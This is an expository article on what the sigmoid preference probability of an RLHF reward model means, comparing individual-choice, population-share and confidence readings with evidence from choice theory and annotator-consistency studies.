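# What a reward model's preference probability means: one annotator's choice, a share of people, or confidence that a response is better

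## How a difference in scores becomes a probability

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to a language model's response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a language model to follow instructions. Next they collect people's judgements about pairs of responses and train a reward model to predict those judgements. Finally they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores.

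A simple formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Suppose a reward model scores two responses to the same prompt, A and B, and the formula gives a probability of 0.6 in favour of A. This could mean that one person, asked repeatedly, would choose A six times in ten, that six people in ten prefer A, or that one should be 60% confident that A is the better response. The arithmetic is the same under all three interpretations, but a developer who adopts one may have good reason to train or test a model in ways that make little sense under another.

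### Labels, scores and the formula

A reward model's training data comes from annotators, who read a prompt and two responses and say which response they prefer. Each record contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to state a preference than to score responses on a consistent scale. Some also ask for more detail, such as a rating of each response from 1 to 5. But according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), the most common practice is to keep only the direction of the preference and discard its strength, so a slight preference and a strong one usually produce the same record. Meta used the strength of preferences to train its Llama 2 models, but stopped doing so for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk at larger scale.

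The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts the network's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. It scores responses A and B in separate passes, each with the prompt, and the two scores are compared only afterwards.

The comparison rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 (Ernst Zermelo had worked on the same model in the 1920s, for tournament results). It assumes that each item has a positive strength, and that the probability of preferring A to B is A's share of their combined strength:

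P(A preferred to B) = v_A / (v_A + v_B)

Reward models work with the logarithm of the strength, r = ln v, which can take any value, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by v_A gives

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference d into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

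A probability of 0.6 for A means odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 3 to 2. The strengths could be 3 and 2, and the score difference is the natural logarithm of their ratio, ln 1.5, or about 0.405. Because score differences add, odds multiply. If the odds are 3 to 2 for A over B and 3 to 2 for B over a third response C, then the odds for A over C must be 9 to 4, a probability of about 0.69.

The scores have no fixed zero. If A scores 2.405 and B scores 2, the difference is 0.405 and the probability that A is preferred is 0.6. Adding 100 to both scores changes neither the difference nor the probability. Because annotators compare responses to the same prompt, the constant could even differ from prompt to prompt without changing any prediction. You therefore can't tell from a score of 2.405 alone whether A is good.

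To train the model, developers penalise it according to how improbable it made the choice that the annotator actually made. For each record the loss is

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If A's reward is 0.405 higher than B's, the loss is 0.51 when the annotator chose A and 0.92 when the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average loss over the whole dataset.

### Deriving the sigmoid from noisy judgements

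Many functions run from 0 to 1, and one reason for using this one starts from a model of how people choose. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* that a person who compares the same two things on different occasions gives different answers. He concluded that the impression an object makes fluctuates around a typical value, and that on each occasion the person picks whichever object makes the stronger impression. Economists and psychologists now call this random utility, meaning a stable value plus noise.

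Thurstone gave the noise a normal distribution, which leads to a function very close to the sigmoid but not exactly the same. Noise with a Gumbel distribution (also called the double exponential) gives the sigmoid exactly. In that distribution, the probability of a value no greater than t is exp(−e^(−t)). Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits the result to Holman and Marley and gives a short proof.

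Let the momentary impressions be r_A + G_A and r_B + G_B, where G_A and G_B are independent Gumbel draws. The annotator chooses A when

r_A + G_A > r_B + G_B

A Gumbel draw is the same thing as −ln Y, where Y is an exponential waiting time with mean 1, the kind of wait that describes the next click of a Geiger counter. Substitute this, take exponentials of both sides, and write v for e^r as before. The condition becomes

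Y_A / v_A < Y_B / v_B

Dividing a waiting time by v_A speeds the clock up by that factor. The choice has become a race between two clocks, one of which rings at rate v_A and the other at rate v_B, and A wins if its clock rings first. The chance that A's clock rings at time t while B's is still silent is v_A e^(−v_A t) × e^(−v_B t), and summing this over all times gives

∫₀^∞ v_A e^(−(v_A + v_B)t) dt = v_A / (v_A + v_B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

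which is the Bradley–Terry formula. With rates of 3 and 2, A's clock rings first three times in five.

R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula in 1959 without assuming any noise. His choice axiom requires that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever other options are available. Luce proved that anyone who satisfies the axiom chooses each option with a probability equal to its strength divided by the total strength of the available options, which for two options is the Bradley–Terry formula.

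The reward difference measures the gap between two responses relative to the noise in annotators' judgments. The standard deviation of a Gumbel draw is about 1.28, so a gap of 0.405 is less than a third of the typical fluctuation in either impression. If annotators judged the same two responses with half the noise, the fitted difference would double to 0.81 and the probability would rise to 0.69. A small reward difference can therefore mean that two responses are close in quality, or that they are far apart but hard to judge.

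We can also learn little about the noise from comparisons of pairs. Yellott showed that distributions other than the Gumbel produce exactly the same sigmoid for pairs, and that only the Gumbel works once people also choose among three options. The noise in the two scores doesn't have to be independent either. Thurstone pointed out that a judge in a generous mood may overrate both specimens at once. A shift common to both cancels when the judge compares them, just as a constant added to both scores does.

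### Where the noise sits

So far, the noise terms G_A and G_B have represented how one person's judgment varies from one occasion to the next. They could instead vary from person to person, with each person's judgment perfectly consistent, and the integral would be the same.

Thurstone's law of comparative judgment applied first to one observer who judges each pair many times (Case I). Thurstone could define the measurement scale so that this observer's impressions had a normal distribution. Case II extended the law to a group whose members judge each pair once, which required the further empirical assumption that impressions were normally distributed across the group. Thurstone thought this assumption was safe as long as the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of the thing being judged.

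The next year Thurstone tested that on a deliberately heterogeneous group of students. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928), 239 Chicago undergraduates compared 21 nationalities and ethnic groups in all 210 pairings, marking which of each pair they would rather associate with. Thurstone calculated one scale value per group and used those values to predict the 210 proportions, with an average error of 0.03. The predictions for pairs that included Jews were the worst, off by 0.06 on average. About 15% of the students were Jewish and prejudice was common among the others, so Thurstone suspected that opinion of Jews had two peaks instead of one. A formula devised for one person's wavering had described a divided group quite well, though it fit worst where the division was probably deepest. The good fit is therefore not evidence that any individual student wavered.

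A third possibility is that the noise comes from annotators' mistakes about which response is better. Psychologists of Thurstone's day often asked people which of two cylinders was heavier, and anyone who picked the lighter one was mistaken. Similarly, if one response to a prompt is in fact better than another, for example because it gets the dosage right, annotators who choose the worse one are mistaken. Current usage shifts easily between these interpretations. Lambert introduces the Bradley–Terry probability as the chance that "a judge prefers" one item to the other, but elsewhere lists a quality score as what a reward model predicts.

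Each of these three readings of the 0.6 corresponds to an established sense of probability surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002).

On the *individual-choice reading*, 0.6 is the fraction of the time one annotator would choose A if asked repeatedly. This is a propensity, meaning the tendency of a repeatable set-up to produce an outcome at a certain rate. The philosopher Charles Peirce described the probability that a die lands a certain way as a "would-be" of the die, comparable to a person's habit. The annotator's propensity to choose A is almost literally a habit, since it belongs to a person.

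On the *population-share reading*, 0.6 is the fraction of a stated population that prefers A. This is a relative frequency, so the number is incomplete until someone names the population. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. A man who doesn't smoke is both a non-smoker and a male non-smoker, and the frequency of an illness may differ between those two classes. Similarly, A might have 60% support among the contractors who label data and 40% among the nurses who will use the product.

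On the *confidence reading*, 0.6 is the degree of belief that A is the better response. Philosophers have often explained degrees of belief through betting. Someone who believes to degree 0.6 that A is better regards 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if A is better. Such a ticket is worth something only if there is a fact that could settle the bet, so this reading, unlike the other two, requires a fact about whether A is better.

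If 60% of annotators prefer A, it is reasonable to be 60% confident that the next annotator, picked at random, will choose A. Confidence that A is better is a different belief, and it takes further argument even when all the noise in annotators' choices is error about a fact. Suppose the true gap in quality were known to be 0.405 in A's favour. A would then certainly be better, and 0.6 would be only the rate at which fallible judges choose it.

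### What fitting recovers

Under any of the readings, training works on the same records, and one can ask what it extracts from them before deciding what the result means. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the records and assume nothing about how they arose. Let P(x, y, y′) be the probability that a record drawn from the data source has prompt x, chosen response y and rejected response y′. The frequency of preference for y over y′ is then

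ω(y over y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / [P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)]

ω is the proportion of recorded comparisons between these two responses that y won. If A won 60 of every 100 comparisons with B, then ω for A is 0.6, no matter who chose or why. Six annotators who always choose A and four who always choose B would give the same ω as ten who each choose A 60% of the time, if all annotators made the same number of comparisons.

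Minimising the loss moves the model's probability towards this frequency. Suppose A and B are the only pair, and A wins 60% of the time. A model that gives A a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.693. At a probability of 0.9, the average loss rises to 0.984, because the loss is high in the 40% of cases where B wins. The average loss is lowest, at 0.673, when the probability is exactly 0.6.

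With many responses, the model may be unable to match every frequency at once, since it has only one score per response. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the average loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of the distances between the data's frequencies and the model's probabilities, where each pair's weight is proportional to how often it appears in the data. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero only when the two agree. Training therefore projects the observed frequencies onto the Bradley–Terry family, meaning that it seeks the closest set of probabilities that scores can produce.

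The projection is exact when the odds for every pair break down into one number per response. Formally, there must be a positive function h such that, for every pair that the data compare,

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

The function h is the strength from the original Bradley–Terry formula, and the score is the logarithm of h. The model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data when the condition holds, the network is flexible enough to represent those scores, and training finds the minimum of the average loss over the data source.

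When no set of scores fits all the comparisons, the model's probability for A over B can differ from the share of comparisons A wins. Suppose that A beats B in 60% of comparisons and B beats C in 60%, but A beats C in only 50%, where scores that fit the first two pairs would require 69%. If the three pairs occur equally often, the best-fitting scores give A a probability of about 0.53 against B and 0.57 against C. Without the comparisons involving C, the probability for A over B would be 0.6.

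More data do not fix this problem. Pukdee and colleagues trained small networks on artificial comparisons among 16 items, once with frequencies that satisfied the condition and once with frequencies altered to violate it while leaving the best-fitting scores the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the same target in both cases. The average error in the probabilities fell from 0.069 to 0.028 where the condition held, and from 0.102 to 0.066 where it did not. In the second case, no set of scores could have eliminated all of the remaining error. Because the experimenters chose the size of the violation, these figures illustrate the mechanism but do not show how far real preference data depart from the formula.

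One way to guarantee an exact fit is to make the chosen and rejected responses independent of each other given the prompt. If chosen responses come from a distribution p₊ and rejected ones from a separate distribution p₋, the score is

r(x, y) = ln [p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)]

Independence is sufficient but not necessary for the condition to hold. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that the formula is more doubtful when, for instance, someone produced the chosen response by editing the rejected one.

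They also note that a developer can create independence deliberately by sampling "good" responses from one generator and "bad" responses from another. If A is 1.5 times as common among the good responses as among the bad, and B is equally common in both, the reward difference is ln 1.5 and the model gives A a probability of 0.6. The Bradley–Terry formula fits such data perfectly, even though no annotator has compared A with B, so the 0.6 doesn't reflect noise in anyone's judgement.

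## How often one annotator would choose a response

In the individual-choice reading, the noise comes from variation in one annotator's judgment. The annotator attaches a stable value to each response, but may sometimes skim a paragraph or weigh clarity more heavily than usual, and so may pick the response they value less. This variation often changes the choice when they value the two responses about equally, but seldom does when they value one much more.

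### A stable value behind a wavering choice

Luce meant the choice axiom, which he presented in his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*, as a theory of such a person. The psychologist Roger Shepard had published a rule of the same form in 1957 for how often people confuse one stimulus with another. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, apply the rule to someone comparing model outputs. They assume that the annotator has an "implicit preference distribution" p*, which gives every possible response a probability, and that these probabilities are the strengths in the Bradley–Terry formula.

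If annotators choose this way, and the comparisons cover every pair, the scores that minimise the loss equal the logarithm of p* plus a constant. Dumoulin and colleagues prove this and illustrate it with a simulated annotator whose p* has two peaks on the number line. After 32,768 comparisons, a small network recovered both peaks. The simulated annotator was built to follow the rule, so the experiment doesn't show whether people do. Dumoulin and colleagues call that "essentially an empirical question".

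This reading is attractive mainly because it lets strength of preference be inferred from choices alone. An annotator who picks A over B 60% of the time has a gap in value of 0.405 between them, and one who picks A 95% of the time has a gap of 2.94, about seven times as large. Most developers discard the strength of preference that annotators state, but they could hope to recover it from how often annotators choose each response.

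Estimating an annotator's choice probability from a single pair would require asking them to judge it many times. Even after 100 independent repeats, an observed rate of 0.6 is only about two standard errors from 0.5. Reward model training instead pools judgments across different pairs. If annotators pick the more polite response in 60% of thousands of comparisons, the model learns to give politeness a small weight. This treats judgments of many pairs, usually by many people, as if they were repetitions of one choice.

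### From choice theory to reward models

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the formula into deep reinforcement learning. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. For each pair, they said which clip they preferred, that the two were equally good, or that they couldn't compare them. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and left out the pairs that contractors couldn't compare.

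Christiano and colleagues justify the formula briefly. They write that one can interpret the learned reward as a predictor of preferences by viewing it as a hidden factor behind the human's judgements and assuming that the probability of preferring a clip depends exponentially on its total reward. They cite Bradley and Terry, Luce and Shepard, and the Elo ratings used in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. These are precedents for the formula, but they don't measure how consistently the contractors chose.

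The same experiments suggest that the formula can be useful even when it wrongly describes how choices are made. Christiano and colleagues also replaced the contractors with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. The program was perfectly consistent, however small the difference in reward, so the size of a fitted reward difference can't reflect how often it would choose one clip over the other. Yet on the robotics tasks, agents trained on 1,400 of these labels did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward.

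For human labels, Christiano and colleagues made one correction. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make some errors at a constant rate, however large the gap. The probability becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 0.05 + 0.9 σ(r_A − r_B)

which can never leave the range from 0.05 to 0.95. Without the correction, a single careless click against a reward difference of 8 adds about 8 to the loss, and training will shrink a justified gap to avoid it. With the correction the same click adds at most 3. The correction also changes what a choice frequency means. A rate of 0.6 now implies a gap of 0.45 instead of 0.41, and a rate of 0.9 implies 2.83 instead of 2.20. How strong a preference seems thus depends on how much of the inconsistency a developer attributes to plain carelessness.

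Researchers often call the noisy chooser *Boltzmann-rational*, after the distribution in physics in which a state's probability falls exponentially with its energy. The model adds a temperature α:

P(A preferred to B) = σ((u_A − u_B) / α)

Here u_A and u_B are the person's values for the two responses. As α approaches zero, the person always picks the response they value more, and as α grows, the choice approaches a coin toss. *RoDiF* (2026), a paper on training robot controllers from unreliable human feedback, calls α "the human rationality", though a higher α means a less consistent person.

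The formula's prediction also depends on using the right values. *RoDiF* gives the example of a task that gives a reward only when the robot reaches a goal. Two clips in which the robot falls short have the same total reward, so the formula of Christiano and colleagues gives each a 50% chance of being chosen, but a person may well prefer the clip in which the robot moves towards the goal. *RoDiF* therefore follows earlier work by Knox and colleagues and replaces reward with advantage, a measure of how good an action is compared with the alternatives.

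### One noise scale for everyone

From an annotator's choices, we can infer only the ratio of the gap to the temperature, which measures how noisy the choices are. If the temperature doubles while the annotator's values stay the same, the ratio halves, and the probability of choosing A falls from 60% to 55%. We therefore can't tell from choices alone whether an annotator is careless with strong preferences or careful with weak ones.

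Standard reward models implicitly give every annotator the same temperature. When annotators' temperatures differ, pooling their choices distorts the gaps unevenly. Suppose two annotators have identical values, but one is four times as noisy as the other. For a gap of 1, the steadier annotator chooses the better response 73% of the time and the noisier one 56%, and the pooled rate of 65% implies a gap of 0.60. For a gap of 4, their rates are 98% and 73%, and the pooled rate of 86% implies a gap of 1.79. The second gap is four times the first but comes out only about three times as large. The distortion could be worse if the steadier annotator handled medical questions and the noisier one handled poems, because differences between medical answers would then come out larger than equal differences between poems.

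One remedy is to estimate how noisy each annotator's choices are. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) infers a reliability score for each annotator along with the correct label for each pair, and reports that training with these scores makes models more robust. The method requires a record of who gave which label. MultiPref, one of the paper's two datasets, includes this, but HelpSteer2 does not, so the researchers used the position of each annotation as a rough substitute. The method also assumes that each pair has a correct label, so someone who consistently prefers B when most people prefer A may get a low reliability score.

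Noise may also change within a session. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state during annotation systematically distort labels, and whether the distortion persists in the trained model. Unlike Thurstone's generous mood, these changes may not cancel out when the rater compares two responses. If tired annotators start to favour short responses, their errors all lean in the same direction. The errors are then no longer independent given the annotator's values, and collecting more labels at the end of a shift won't average them out.

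### Asking the same person twice

The obvious test of this reading is to show an annotator the same pair again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that most widely used RLHF datasets don't allow this, because the same person rarely rates the same output twice. Repeats take time and money. They also lengthen the task, and Amidei (2020) warns in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* that longer tasks encourage carelessness and slipping standards. Memory causes the opposite error, because an annotator who recalls and repeats the first answer will seem more consistent than they are.

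Amidei suggests looking for cycles instead, where an annotator prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This needs no repeated comparisons, but it is a weak test when annotators can't declare ties. An annotator who chooses at random avoids a cycle 75% of the time, while one who chooses A over B and B over C at odds of 3 to 2, and A over C at odds of 9 to 4, avoids one 78% of the time. Amidei therefore recommends the method only where ties are allowed, and notes that it works less well for vague criteria such as overall quality, because people may switch standards from one pair to the next.

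*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small repeat study. Participants compared two responses to one of their own past ChatGPT queries. The same model wrote both, once with personal information about the participant and once without. After three days, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same response as before in 51 of the 75 (68%).

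| First judgement | Same response preferred three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The difference between "slightly" and "much" is in the direction the reading predicts, but with so few comparisons it could easily be chance (about 1.4 standard errors from zero). The low overall rate is more informative, because the researchers had selected pairs of responses that differed substantially. Some of the changes may be small, since even a move from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as no longer preferring the same response. The researchers found the "slightly better" judgements too inconsistent to use, and tested their reward model only on the "much better" ones.

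The larger repeat studies concern a different kind of choice. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given eight features of each patient, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependents. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled. The analysis covers 404 people who passed attention checks in at least three sessions, which were about two days apart on average. They departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair.

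These people seem more consistent than the ten who judged chatbot responses, but partly because the two studies measure consistency differently. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, independently on each occasion, gives the same answer on two occasions 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), the same rate as in the smaller study.

Keswani and colleagues also tested whether consistency rises with the gap in value. For each participant, they fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the pairs that did not repeat, then used it to calculate how far apart that person placed the two patients in each repeated pair. Each additional unit of gap was associated with about 4 percentage points more consistency. This is good evidence for the direction of the effect, but a straight-line fit can't confirm the exact shape of the sigmoid.

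The evidence gave less support to the assumption of a single noise scale. Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median on two measures: the stability of their repeated answers and the stability of the decision models fitted to each session. They then trained a separate Bradley–Terry network for each person. The networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people in the less stable half on both measures than for people in the more stable half on both.

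It is harder to tell whether people's underlying values changed. Models fitted to the same person's answers in different sessions agreed slightly less as the time between the sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). Of the 208 people with less stable answers, 153 also had less stable fitted models. Their values may have been shifting, but noisy answers also make fitted models vary when values are constant. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from choices alone why someone changed, and need to ask people for their reasons.

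*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reported two earlier experiments, which followed 30 and then 82 people through up to ten sessions of kidney decisions. Keswani and colleagues say it found that individuals wavered on the same pairs that people disagreed about, and they report the same pattern in their own data. A probability near 0.5 may therefore reflect both disagreement between people and inconsistency within one person.

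One annotator's repeated judgments can also vary less than judgments from different annotators. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in reversed order after a long delay, every new rating fell within one point of the old one. Two different annotators' ratings of overall similarity were that close only 78% of the time. The annotators were judging similarity, which is not the same as stating a preference.

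### Labels with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators often lack the values that the studies above assume their choices express. They take the term *non-attitude* from research on opinion surveys, where the political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that some people, asked the same political question months apart, gave answers that were close to random. Such people have no opinion but answer anyway, out of politeness or to avoid seeming ignorant.

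A *constructed preference* is one a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes people constructing preferences during interviews about kidney allocation. Four participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while they were reasoning about it.

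Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses. They found 44 cases where one person scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once, and the scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator scored a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. That answer could be seen as either balanced or evasive. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as errors such as not reading the response, and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view.

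These proportions don't describe annotation in general, because the analysis included only cases where the scores diverged. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could hold a real preference about the content. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores.

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. It contains no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts that they judged equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. For two requests about reverse-engineering software, the share was 22%, but the average ratings were nearly the same, as one would expect if individual ratings varied randomly. For two requests to override a reactor's safety controls, the share was 24%, and the average rating was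 80 for one and 65 for the other. The wording seems to have affected the ratings, unless the annotators saw a real difference between the requests.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out the more inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent annotators also gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, so the filter made the verdicts stricter. Annotators counted as inconsistent if their ratings varied widely across different prompts on the same theme, relative to their ratings overall. This doesn't measure whether someone would answer the same question differently. Someone who rates everything about a dangerous topic near 100 will count as consistent, while someone who distinguishes mild requests from graphic ones may not. The result shows that the verdict depends on whose ratings are included, but it doesn't show that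 the excluded ratings were uninformative. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

They also discuss a defense of random utility. If an annotator chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, the annotator has a weak preference of measurable strength, and training on it is defensible. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but object that the model doesn't separate these from non-attitudes, or from choices based on features a model shouldn't learn, such as the order of presentation. Defenders can add parameters for individual annotators and items, but Ghafouri and colleagues think non-attitudes need different treatment rather than a larger noise term.

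An annotator who has no view about responses A and B and tosses a fair coin will choose each half the time, and the reward model will correctly learn to score them equally. But if annotators without a view tend to click on the longer response, the model learns to reward length.

If an annotator sometimes guesses, how often they choose a response is not a reliable measure of how strongly they prefer it. Suppose an annotator reads carefully one time in five and always picks A when they do, but guesses with even odds the rest of the time. They pick A with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. On the standard interpretation, this annotator is nearly indifferent, even though they firmly prefer A whenever they read carefully. Christiano and colleagues' 10% correction allows for this kind of guessing, but only at a fixed rate that the developer has to choose in advance.

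To check annotators for inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, 500 repeats add only $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to expose someone who answers at random but far too few to tell whether an annotator would choose A over B 60% of the time.

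## The share of people who prefer a response

Most preference datasets contain judgments by many people. Under the population-share reading, the labels vary because these people have different, stable preferences, so a probability of 0.6 means that 60% of them prefer response A.

Reading the probability as a share of people requires no theory of how one person's judgment varies, and it works even where people want different things, as when some users want advice after a breakup and others want sympathy. A researcher can also check the number fairly easily by polling more people. Recent theoretical work often defines preference probabilities this way. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the number as the probability that a randomly chosen human prefers one response to another, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) defines it as the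 fraction of annotators who do.

### Deriving the formula from people who never waver

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, call this the "canonical interpretation" of the formula. Under this interpretation, the formula gives the chance that an annotator drawn at random from the population chooses A. They point out that the best-known RLHF papers never explained what was random about the annotations, and they give three assumptions that would justify the formula.

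1. Each response to a prompt has a fixed score r.
2. Each annotator adds a personal bias b to the score of each response, and always chooses the response with the higher total.
3. Across annotators, the difference between the biases for two responses follows the standard logistic distribution, in which the probability of a value no greater than t is σ(t).

The formula follows in two lines. An annotator chooses A when

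r_A + b_A > r_B + b_B, or equivalently b_B − b_A < r_A − r_B

By the third assumption, this holds for a fraction σ(r_A − r_B) of annotators. If the reward difference is 0.405, the people who choose B are those whose bias towards B is greater than 0.405, and they make up 40% of the population. The same 40% would choose B if asked again.

Sun and colleagues note that the third assumption holds if each annotator's bias for each response is an independent Gumbel draw with the same scale. This is the same race between clocks as before, except that the draws now vary between people and stay fixed for each person. The assumption is consistent even though an annotator's bias between A and C is the sum of their biases between A and B and between B and C. Two independent logistic variables do not add up to a logistic one, but these two biases are not independent, because both involve B.

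Sun and colleagues call r an "oracle" utility and b a "bias", which suggests that annotators depart from a correct score. But the derivation works equally well if r is the centre of the population's opinions about a response and b is one person's taste. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the same formula follows from fixed scores and random comparisons, so their derivation gives no reason to prefer the share-of-people reading to the individual-choice reading.

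The exact shape of the distribution matters little for moderate majorities. If 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, then 69.2% prefer A to C with Gumbel biases and 69.4% with normally distributed biases. The shape matters more for small minorities. When both majorities are 90%, the share that prefers C to A is 1.2% with Gumbel biases and 0.5% with normally distributed ones.

The assumption that biases are independent and equally spread out is much harder to defend. Someone who favours A because it is short will probably favour other short responses too, so their biases toward different responses are related. People also differ more about a risqué joke than about a weather report, so biases are more spread out for some responses than for others.

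The share of people also differs from the share of choices when annotators are inconsistent. In the studies of kidney allocation, people departed from their usual answer up to 20% of the time. If everyone did so 20% of the time when comparing A and B, and two thirds of people preferred A, then A would receive 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 60% of the choices. A 60% share of the labels could therefore reflect a 67% majority of people.

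### Naming the population

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that applies social choice theory to preference training. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions. The survey defines the preference probability over a "target population" of annotators. A reward model must generalise from its training prompts and responses to new ones, and from the sampled annotators to a broader population of users.

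The share of annotators who prefer a response can differ from the share of users who do. Suppose 70% of younger people and 30% of older people prefer response A. If three quarters of the annotators are young, A wins 60% of the comparisons. If half the users are young and half are old, 50% of them prefer A, and if three quarters are old, 40% do. Collecting more labels from the same mix of annotators would make the estimate of the 60% more precise but would not correct the difference from the users' share.

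A developer who knew the annotators' ages could reweight the labels. But *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of reward models' biases against African American Language, notes that outsiders can see little about who annotates most reward datasets. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular language models. Lambert's open questions include whether these workers' preferences transfer to users, and whether the workers follow their instructions or their own values. If a contractor picks A because the guidelines favour cautious answers, the label records a judgment about which response fits the guidelines, and the contractor may prefer B.

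Whether the share needs to be representative depends on why a developer consults annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes several purposes. If annotators stand in for the designers, they should presumably resemble them. If they supply evidence that the designers lack, it may be more useful to choose them for what they know. If they have authority of their own, it comes partly from being a "mini-legislature", a suitably random sample of the community. Only this last purpose makes a representative share valuable in itself, and a pool of contractors hired for speed or fluency is unlikely to provide one.

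### When majorities form a cycle

Even with the right population, unlimited labels and nobody wavering, the fitted probability can differ from the share. The simplest example has three equally large groups:

- one ranks the responses A, B, C
- one ranks them B, C, A
- one ranks them C, A, B

Suppose three equal groups of people rank three responses A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, and two thirds prefer B to C. In the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply, so these two odds of 2 to 1 imply odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, for A over C. The true share is one third, because only the first group prefers A to C. Munos and colleagues use this example, known as Condorcet's paradox, to show that a population's preferences can be inconsistent even when each member's are consistent. Here, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

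If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal, and every fitted probability is 0.5. Each pair has a two-thirds majority, but someone who read these probabilities as shares would conclude that people were evenly split on every pair.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, turn this into a measure of misfit by adding the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A. If the odds come from scores, the sum must be zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. In the example, the sum is 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. Anyone with enough labels on all three pairs can run this test without training a model.

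Dong and colleagues also find that a more detailed internal representation of the responses can make this problem worse. A reward model that can't distinguish A from C must give them the same score, so it predicts 50% where the share is one third. A model that can distinguish them avoids this error but has to fit the whole cycle. In experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the error from failing to distinguish responses fell as the representation became more detailed, while the error from inconsistent majorities rose. Total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

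### The fit ranks responses by Borda count

The fit can go wrong even without cycles. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove a general result about what the scores represent when people disagree. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input. The annotator's identity is one example, and the day of the week could be another.

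Their theorem concerns the Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate earns one point from each voter for every rival that voter ranks lower. Averaged over voters, a response's Borda count is the sum of the shares of voters who prefer it to each of the other responses. Under the theorem, one response gets a higher fitted score than another exactly when its Borda count is higher. This result requires unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a model free to give each response any score.

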